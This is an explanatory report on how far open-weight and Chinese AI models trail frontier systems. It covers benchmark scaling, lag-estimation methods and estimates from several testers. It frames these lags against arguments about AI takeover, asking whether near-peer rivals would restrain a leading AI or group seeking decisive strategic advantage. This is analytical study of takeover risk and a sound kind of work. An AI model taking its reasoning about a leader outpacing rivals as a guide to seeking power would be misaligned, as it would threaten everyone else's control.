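# How far trailing and open-weight AI models lag the frontier, and whether a leader would have near-peers

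## What the lag is and why it matters for AI takeover

AI developers reach any given level of capability at different times, and several research groups now estimate the lag between them. They usually measure it by how long ago the best system was at a trailing system's current level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days on 3 December 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That figure is based on when a model available only through its developer's own service first reached the same score. Other estimates from 2026, for different models and kinds of task, range from about two months to about ten.

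These lags matter for the risk of AI takeover, in which an AI system, or a small group of people controlling one, seizes power over everyone else. If several developers always stay within a few months of one another, perhaps nobody can get far enough ahead to try. Whether that follows depends on what the lag measures.

### Models, weights and benchmarks

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

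Training sets these numbers. The developer starts with random weights, runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Post-training then teaches the finished base model to reason and carry out tasks, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training process reinforces whatever led to success. Post-training alone can produce a new flagship model. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by giving the older Kimi K3 much more post-training compute, spent on hundreds of kinds of task, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The score on the company's internal test of long coding jobs rose from about 56% to 61%.

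A developer can improve a model more cheaply through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Chinese developers are often accused of relying on it. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Kimi K3 came close to Western models on popular benchmarks but fell well short in cyber tasks and mathematics, a pattern that might point to distillation. A developer that distills needs access to the stronger model's outputs, so how fast it improves depends partly on the leader continuing to offer a product.

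A trained model's weights are stored as a file. The developer of a closed model keeps that file private and lets customers send requests to its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, modify it and pass it on. The hardware requirement can be large. At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro's weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. Open-weight also implies fewer freedoms than open-source, because the license can restrict how the model is used. Willison (2026) pointed out that Kimi K3's license requires businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if their revenue exceeds $20 million in a year.

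The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, the developer permanently loses these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI also credits open weights with real benefits. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and build on a model that no provider can later change.

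Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, contains 132 programming tasks and gives credit only for changes the software's maintainer would accept. Because a model can be strong in one area and weak in another, testers often combine many benchmarks into an index. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, averages nine evaluations across knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In October, K3.1 Pro led all models on one of the nine, a set of command-line tasks, with 67%. On another, which tests scientific research workflows, it scored 34% against the leader's 63%. A single figure for how far behind a model is averages over differences of that size.

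### Who leads and who trails in December 2026

The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. Companies use the word more loosely. Amazon (2026), for example, calls its new Ergo a "frontier open-weights model", although by Raschka's count a closed model had reached Ergo's score 177 days before 3 December.

Three American companies are at or near the frontier. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The order depends on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven valuable fields, but judged it poor at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

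A trailing developer is one whose best model is below the frontier. Strictly, that includes Google, but people usually mean companies further back. When Artificial Analysis launched the current version of its index in late October, the leader scored 58, K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai each scored 32. Trailing developers can still lead in a specialty, as Meta did when one of its models had the best score on one of the index's nine evaluations.

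| Developer | Country | Current model or family | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | Private |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | Private |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 | Private |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Public |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Public |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Public |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Some public |
| Meta | US | Muse | Some public |
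| Amazon | US | Ergo | Public |
| xAI | US | Grok | Mostly private |

Some coverage, such as Constellation Research's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3*, now calls xAI "SpaceXAI". Smaller open-weight developers include Mistral in France and Thinking Machines in the United States.

### The crowded-world argument

The idea that close competition protects against takeover comes from a long dispute about how suddenly powerful AI will arrive. The economist Robin Hanson defended the gradual view in 2008, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano later became its main advocate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an overwhelmingly intelligent one. It adds that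 the earlier AI will already provide almost as much military capability.

The crowded-world argument then holds that sudden jumps in technology are rare and that one project is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined. It concludes that AI will advance continuously across many projects, which buy and steal technology from one another. Whenever one AI or project grows strong enough to consider seizing power, others only slightly weaker will exist, and coalitions of them will restrain it.

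This version follows Kokotajlo (2019), who disputed it in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Kokotajlo had heard it from several people, who often attributed it to Christiano. A "decisive strategic advantage" is an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Kokotajlo later conceded, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that a key part of the reply was flawed. Hanson still holds a version of the gradual view. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) put the probability of one AI improving itself in secret until it overpowers everyone at much less than one percent, arguing that this would require very lumpy advances, broadly useful techniques and long-kept secrets all together, and that each is rare.

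Even if AI progress is continuous, one project could be years ahead of its nearest rival. The argument therefore also needs the empirical premise that the runners-up stay close, and the measured lag is evidence on that premise. If the best open-weight model is three months behind and the second company is closer still, the premise looks sound, at least for now.

But whether a given lag leaves the follower "only slightly weaker" depends on the speed of progress. Kokotajlo's review defines a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that pace, three months would bring as much change as two and a half to twenty-five years did then. A country that industrialized two and a half years after its neighbor could probably still defend itself, but one that industrialized twenty-five years later would be much less secure.

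### Four meanings of "how far behind?"

People who quote a lag may be comparing open models with closed ones, one country with another, the second-place company with the leader, or released models with unreleased ones. These lags differ in length, and they matter for AI takeover in different ways.

Most published figures compare open models with closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. AISI's own cyber tests, on models available by mid-2026, found a lag of four to seven months. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar capabilities circulate without safeguards. For the crowded-world argument, the open-weight level is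 a minimum, because any actor with the hardware has at least that much capability.

That floor rises in jumps. On 27 October, K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's own service, but the company had not published the weights, so the best downloadable model was 26 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) also records. The release immediately cut the gap to the October leader to 12 points, although nobody had learned how to build a better model.

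The lag between countries, usually the United States and China, is distinct from the open-weight lag, even though the strongest closed models are American and the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese. American companies also publish weights, and Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was about three months behind China's K3.1 Pro. A Chinese developer can also keep its best model closed, as Moonshot briefly did in October, and a comparison based on downloadable weights then understates what China has.

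The gap between the leading companies is much smaller. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's model a two-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's figure for May equated eight points with four months, so two points is very roughly a month. Anthropic's model was still ahead in software engineering. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that by 23 October another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, had tied for first place and Google was closer to the lead than at any time since February. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic led the index a few weeks later. Any near-equal rivals to a leading AI would most likely come from these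 companies, because their models are close in capability and they own or rent very large numbers of chips.

All of these comparisons use released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the charted scores earlier with internal models, which are models they have not released to the public. A takeover attempt would presumably involve a developer's strongest system, released or not. The lag between two companies' best internal models could be longer or shorter than the lag between their released models, depending on how long each company holds its models back.

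### Near-peers

The crowded-world argument holds only if a leader has rivals that can act effectively against it. A near-peer is an actor whose AI is close enough to the leader's, in quality and quantity, to resist the leader or impose substantial losses on it. A near-peer need not be the leader's equal, since a weaker defender can still make an attack too damaging to the attacker to be worth attempting. Benchmark scores measure only the quality of an actor's AI, not its quantity.

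The number of copies of a model an organization can run depends on its inference compute, the computing power available to run a trained model. If its chips can perform $C$ operations per second and one working copy needs $c$, it can run about $C/c$ copies at once. Suppose the leader has enough chips for 100,000 copies, and a rival has the same weights but a hundredth of the chips. The rival can run only 1,000 copies. The lag between their models is zero, but the leader has a hundred times as many copies to write code, look for security flaws or do research. An actor that downloads an open-weight model gets the quality of that model but no additional chips to run it on.

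A model's performance also depends on how much inference compute it spends on each task. In Artificial Analysis's October results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its low effort setting and 58 at its maximum, for about ten times the cost per task. That 23-point difference is nearly twice the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro. An actor short of chips therefore has to choose between running a few copies at high effort and many at low effort, and a benchmark run at maximum effort overstates the capability of any actor that lacks the chips to use that setting at scale.

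One advantage of trailing models is that they are often cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which got equally far. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a loose guide to the computing power used. Taken at face value, these prices would let GLM-5.2's operator run nearly twice as many copies on the same budget. That would help against a leader with twice the computing power but do little against one with ten times as much.

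## How a lag in months is calculated

One model's lag behind another can be measured in time or in score. The two measures can move in opposite directions, so a reader needs to know which one a published figure uses.

### Time lag and score gap

The lags in days and months quoted so far are time lags. The score gap is the difference in score between the frontier and the trailing model on the same date. Let $F(t)$ be the best score of any model on release by date $t$, and $s(t)$ the best score of any trailing model (any open-weight one, say) by the same date. Then

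$$\text{score gap} = F(t) - s(t), \qquad \text{time lag} = t - u,$$

where $u$ is the first date on which $F(u) \geq s(t)$. On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the score gap is a vertical distance and the time lag a horizontal one. The line for $F$ is a staircase, because it stays flat until somebody releases a better model and then jumps.

In an invented example, a leader reaches a score of 100 in month 0, 104 in month 6, 108 in month 12 and 120 in month 15. A follower reaches 104 in month 12, 108 in month 16 and 112 in month 24.

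| Month | Leader | Follower | Score gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 108 | 104 | 4 points | 6 months |
| 16 | 120 | 108 | 12 points | 4 months |
| 24 | 120 | 112 | 8 points | 9 months |

Between months 12 and 16, the follower's lag fell from six months to four, but the score gap tripled because the leader had just made a large jump. Over the next eight months, the leader released nothing and the follower closed a third of the gap. Its lag still more than doubled, to nine months, because the leader had passed the follower's new score of 112 in month 15. If neither releases anything, the score gap stays the same while the lag grows by a day every day.

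The lag is ambiguous when the leader's score stays flat for a period. In month 16 the follower scores 108, a level the leader reached in month 12 and surpassed in month 15. The lag is four months if counted from when the leader reached that level, but only one month if counted from when the leader surpassed it. Real scores are rarely exactly equal, but the ambiguity becomes important when a method treats close scores as ties, as Epoch AI's does.

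A lag read off the staircase depends only on the order of the scores. Stretching the top half of the scale to twice its length would double every score gap there but wouldn't change any lag.

### Item response theory

Both measures need a scale that works for weak and strong models alike. No single benchmark provides one for long, because a test cannot distinguish between the best models once they answer nearly everything correctly. Testers therefore use item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It uses right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together.

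The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, uses the simplest version. CAISI (2026) gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Two units below, it succeeds 12% of the time, and two units above, 88%. Rearranging the formula gives

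$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - \delta_j.$$

The fraction on the left is the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If we subtract one model's equation from another's for the same task, the difficulty cancels and only the difference in ability remains. Under this equation, a stronger model's odds of success are therefore higher than a weaker model's by the same factor on every task.

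To estimate the abilities, CAISI collected results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found the values of $\theta$ and $\delta$ that best fit them. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally, so that a benchmark with thousands of questions would not dominate the estimates.

CAISI reports ability in points modeled on Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in the same month, scored 800. In the usual Elo convention, 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in odds, so a 460-point gap means

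$$10^{460/400} \approx 14$$

times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI's own rule of thumb, a threefold change per 200 points, is a rounded version of the same convention and gives about 12.5.

Fourteenfold odds sounds like an enormous difference, but how much it changes the success rate depends on the task:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
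| 90% | 99% |

On a benchmark that mixes these three kinds of task equally, DeepSeek's model would score 50% and OpenAI's about 85%. The odds ratio from those totals is only 5.5, although it is 14 on every individual task. CAISI's actual results show a similar pattern. On ARC-AGI-2, a non-public set of abstract reasoning puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%, an odds ratio of 4.4. The two were nearly level on some mathematics and science tests. Under the statistical model, the tests being easy can account for only part of this, because the model assumes each system has a single ability for all tasks.

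### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a close relative of this formula. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method, which starts from a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, which becomes its ECI, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The extra term $\alpha_b$ is a slope that describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are more similar in difficulty.

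Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. A lead of ten percentage points on a benchmark can therefore reflect a large or small difference in capability.

The method can place two models on the same scale even if they have never taken the same test, as long as other results connect them. In a simpler case, where the models share one test, suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, while a new model scores 90% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. Assume for simplicity that all slopes equal 1. A score of 90% then means a model's capability is 2.2 units above the test's difficulty, and a score of 50% means the two are equal. The medium test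 is therefore 2.2 units harder than the easy one, the hard test is 2.2 units harder than the medium one, and the new model is 2.2 units more capable than the old one. The formula also predicts that the old model would score 10% on the hard test, which it never took.

Real data contain thousands of such links, many of which disagree slightly, and a computer finds the values that fit best overall. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. To get a score, a model needs at least four results between 10% and 90%, because results near either end are weak evidence of how far above or below the benchmark a model is.

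Epoch sets the ECI scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Epoch has to choose the scale because the data don't determine it. The predictions stay the same if 100 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are multiplied by ten and the slopes are divided by ten.

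Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new results can change older models' scores and the published gaps between them, though not their release dates. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that scores may shift slightly, but the shifts can be substantial at the frontier, where there are few results. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the May 2026 data and 10.7 points behind in the September data, although neither model had changed.

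Reducing a model to one number also hides its particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that their formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. That is a good fit, but there were exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that required reading images.

### When has a model caught up?

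The simplest way to turn ECI scores into a lag is to find when a closed model first scored at least as high as the open model. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, which was 153 days, or five months, earlier. No closed model had matched Kimi K2.6's score before then, because the previous record was GPT-5 Pro's 150.2. These three models are in the same order in the revised September scores.

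This treats each score as exact. Kimi K2.6 was less than two points behind Gemini 3 Pro, and a slightly different selection of benchmarks might have reversed them. In its May 2026 study, Epoch AI built that uncertainty into the definition of catching up:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, take the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far.
2. Create many alternative datasets, called bootstrap samples, by drawing at random from the full collection of benchmark scores. A score can be drawn more than once, so each sample repeats some results and omits others. Refit the entire index on each sample.
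3. Within each sample, compare the open-weight model with every past frontier model. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, count it as having caught up.
4. Find the most recent date on which the frontier model was one that the open-weight model has caught up with. The lag is the number of days since then. Average these lags over all the days in the period.

The comparison in step 3 has to take place within each sample because much of the uncertainty is common to all strong models. A sample that omits some difficult benchmarks can move all their scores up or down together. In the May data, the plausible range was 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Although these ranges overlap, GPT-5.5 Pro can be ahead in nearly every sample if the two scores rise and fall together.

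Epoch's procedure gives an average lag of four months. Its 5% rule favors the open-weight model, because a closed model counts as ahead only if it has the higher ECI in more than 95% of the samples. When Epoch instead used the single best estimate for each model and required the open-weight model to have the higher ECI, the average lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6 illustrates how that generosity shortens a lag. Suppose its distance from each rival varies between samples along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure). A closed model can then be up to 2.5 points ahead and still score lower in 5% of the samples. Kimi K2.6 therefore counts as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, which is 1.9 points ahead, but not with GPT-5.2 Pro, which is 2.6 points ahead. Its lag is counted from 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro at the frontier, and falls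 from 153 days to 130. With a standard deviation of 2 points, Kimi K2.6 also catches up with GPT-5.2 Pro. The next frontier models came out on 5 February, so the lag falls to 74 days.

The example also shows a weakness in the rule, which is that less precise measurement makes the follower look closer even if no model has changed. The four-month figure is best read as the shortest average lag that the data do not clearly rule out, and the six-month figure as the central estimate. Someone preparing for dangerous capabilities to appear in downloadable models may reasonably plan around four months. The six-month figure is a fairer test of the claim that a leader has close rivals, because the four-month figure resolves the uncertainty in the rivals' favor.

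### Converting points into months

Epoch's May study also measured the score gap, which averaged 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. To convert this into time one needs to know how fast the frontier moves. In September 2026, Epoch AI took the 13 models that had set a new record on release between September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and June 2026. A straight line through their scores rises by 14 points a year. Dividing gives

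$$\frac{8 \text{ points}}{14 \text{ points per year}} \approx 0.57 \text{ years} \approx 7 \text{ months}.$$

This lag is almost twice the four months that Epoch reported for the same models on the same index. Most of the difference comes from the 5% rule, because dividing average scores gives the follower no credit for near-ties. The right comparison is with the stricter estimate of six months.

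The remaining month or so is about what one would expect from fitting a straight line to record scores that rise in steps. Epoch's trend line passed Kimi K2.6's September score of 151.0 around the end of August 2025, but no actual model did so until Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November, because the record stayed just above 150 for more than three months. At its release, Kimi K2.6 was therefore seven and a half months behind the trend line but five months behind the actual record. If developers improve steadily in private and release their improvements in batches, the line may be closer to what the leaders could do at the time. The units also differ slightly, because the 8 points come from the May version of the index and the 14 from the September version.

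The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast the frontier is rising. Before reasoning models, it rose by only 6 points a year, so an 8-point gap would have meant a lag of 16 months. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag is about 5 points, but if AI progress became ten times as fast, the same lag would be about 47 points. That is more than the 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, though nobody knows whether the ECI would keep its meaning over such a range.

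### Which day to count from

The 93-day lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a simpler method than Epoch's. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because the tests in the firm's better-known Intelligence Index change from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis also builds the Progress Index with item response theory, so that models released years apart share one scale. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the weights became public, with no special treatment for near-ties.

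Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December, another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The frontier score was then 368, so the gap was 31 points. These are Progress Index points and cannot be compared with ECI points.

A third option is to count from 27 October, when Moonshot's own service already offered the model. This gives a lag of 56 days, or less if the service had opened earlier. This is the relevant date for judging how quickly Moonshot can build a model, but what everyone else can run depends on when the weights were released.

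Moonshot had followed the same order with the earlier Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the company opened its service immediately and promised the weights by 27 July 2026. Epoch dates the release to 16 July. The first closed model with a higher ECI score was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was 133 days behind on 16 July and 144 days behind on the promised date for the weights. The 11-day delay is a small part of that lag, but the delay would be a much larger part if lags shrank to a few weeks, or if a developer kept a strong model on its own servers for months before publishing the weights.

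Lags at release are also a poor way to compare followers, because they are measured on different days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, a difference of 111 days. But Kimi's lag had grown by then. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind, a difference of 84 days.

A follower's lag drops when it releases a better model, then grows by a day every day until its next release, so the lag at release is the lowest point in each cycle. If a follower starts each cycle $L$ days behind and releases a new model every $T$ days, its average lag is about $L + T/2$. Starting at 64 days and releasing every six months, it would be about 155 days behind on average. Raschka's figures, which include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, are measured on release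 day, when open-weight models were closest to the frontier. Epoch's daily averages include the days between releases, so they would be longer under the same rule for catching up.

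## What general benchmarks show, and why estimates disagree

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag even more than the choice of rule. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, its own technical report indicated that the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI tested the same model on a different set of tasks and found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

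### The main estimates

Epoch AI's first report, in 2024, put open-weight models about a year behind closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The drop is weak evidence that open models were catching up, because the October figure averages the whole period since January 2023, which overlaps with much of the history in the 2024 report, and it uses the newer ECI scale and counts near-ties as catching up. The lag also varied a lot within that period. In mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which closed the gap until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

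Epoch AI's average lag of four months for January to May 2026 is slightly higher than its October estimate, but the lag may not have grown, because Epoch changed its method again. In October it averaged over score levels, measuring how long after a closed model an open one reached each level. In May it averaged over days, which gives long quiet periods more weight. Epoch also says four months may be an underestimate, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

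Epoch AI also found that Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Epoch regards the gap between countries as much the same as the one between open and closed models. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

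CAISI estimates longer lags. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, which is also its estimate of the usual American lead over China. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was probably the best open-weight model at the time. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026), a study on the forum LessWrong, reports the longest recent lags. It used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

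The shortest estimates come from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the index's June 2026 scores to calculate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind at release and GLM-5.2 was 3.4. Artificial Analysis is an independent firm, and its tests gave V4 Pro almost the same lag as DeepSeek's own report did, so dishonest reporting by DeepSeek can't be the main reason CAISI's estimate differs.

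| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 under a stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | China and the US | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 |
| Ihle and colleagues | Open and closed, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
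| Ihle and colleagues | Open and closed, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 |

### Where DeepSeek V4 Pro falls behind

CAISI ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table compares its scores with those of GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 4.6, which DeepSeek's report presented as V4 Pro's equal.

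| Test | Public? | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 63% | no result | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91% | 87% | 90% |
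| FrontierScience (olympiad and research science) | Yes | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 92% | 90% | 97% |

On the six tests from SWE-Bench Verified down, DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%. Alone, those results would support DeepSeek's claim that the models were equals. On ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking challenges, which DeepSeek's report did not include, V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%.

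CAISI is part of the US government, so readers may suspect that it chose tests that make a Chinese model look bad. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and didn't select benchmarks based on their results. That rules out one kind of bias, but weighting the five domains equally is still a judgment. If we count only the nine tests in the table, the three on which DeepSeek does badly carry half the weight, because ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges each make up a whole domain, while the three mathematics tests share a fifth. Giving mathematics and science more weight would shorten the estimated lag.

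No weighting is neutral, but some suit a given question better than others. In a contest between an AI attempting a takeover and its rivals, writing software and breaking into computers would probably matter much more than competition mathematics. CAISI's weights therefore seem more sensible for this question than those of an index made up mostly of exam questions.

CAISI might also have run the model badly. It downloaded the weights, ran the model on machines it rented with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That is good evidence that the model was working properly, but weaker evidence that CAISI ran it well on PortBench and the hacking challenges, where the model works through many steps inside a program that passes its commands to a computer. CAISI used the same simple program for every model and capped the text each could process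 at one million weighted tokens per task on those two benchmarks. A model that needs more text, or that its developer tuned for a different program, would lose points. CAISI suspects that such choices explain why its SWE-Bench Verified scores are lower than other testers'.

Another weakness of the hacking result is that CAISI ran only a subset of the tasks on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest with its statistical model. Outsiders also cannot inspect PortBench. ARC-AGI-2 is more reassuring on both counts because an independent foundation made it and publishes its own results. A reader commenting on the study by Ihle and colleagues pointed out that the official score for Opus 4.6 was about 69%, against CAISI's 63%. CAISI averages the tasks differently, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign here that CAISI inflated the American scores.

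### Training towards public tests

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without making the model much more useful, by training it on the test's questions or on tasks that closely resemble them. This is harder with a held-out benchmark, whose questions are not public. Ihle and colleagues' study covers eight held-out benchmarks and nine public ones, which makes it the most direct comparison of the two kinds.

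For each benchmark, the study sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The two ranges in the table come from about 110 such measurements, smoothed over time.

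Both ranges are probably somewhat too long to compare with lags at release. An open-weight model that makes a big jump passes several score levels at once, and the study counts the older gaps it closes as well as the newest. A commenter on the study calculated that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 score for DeepSeek V4 Pro would add one gap of five months and another of eight or nine, and a co-author agreed. Raschka's method would count only the five-month gap. Counting older gaps affects public and held-out tests alike, so it doesn't explain why the held-out lag is nearly twice as long.

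Three other problems affect the held-out tests more, and all would make closed models look further ahead than they are. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted versions sometimes work slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI funded one of the held-out benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. Testing closed models on ARC-AGI sends the questions through their developers' servers. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running the weights itself and still found large gaps on its two non-public tests, so poor hosting probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

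CAISI's results for GPT-5.4 mini suggest that the rest may not be due to training towards the test. GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%. On PortBench, which is not public, they scored 41% and 44%. If DeepSeek had inflated its public score by training towards the test and OpenAI had not, DeepSeek's model should have done worse on PortBench than an OpenAI model with a similar public score, but it did slightly better. OpenAI may also have trained its small model towards public tests, or both models may be weaker than Opus 4.6 in a way that shows up only on harder or less familiar tasks. The second explanation fits the results on the hacking challenges, which are public, better than leaked questions do.

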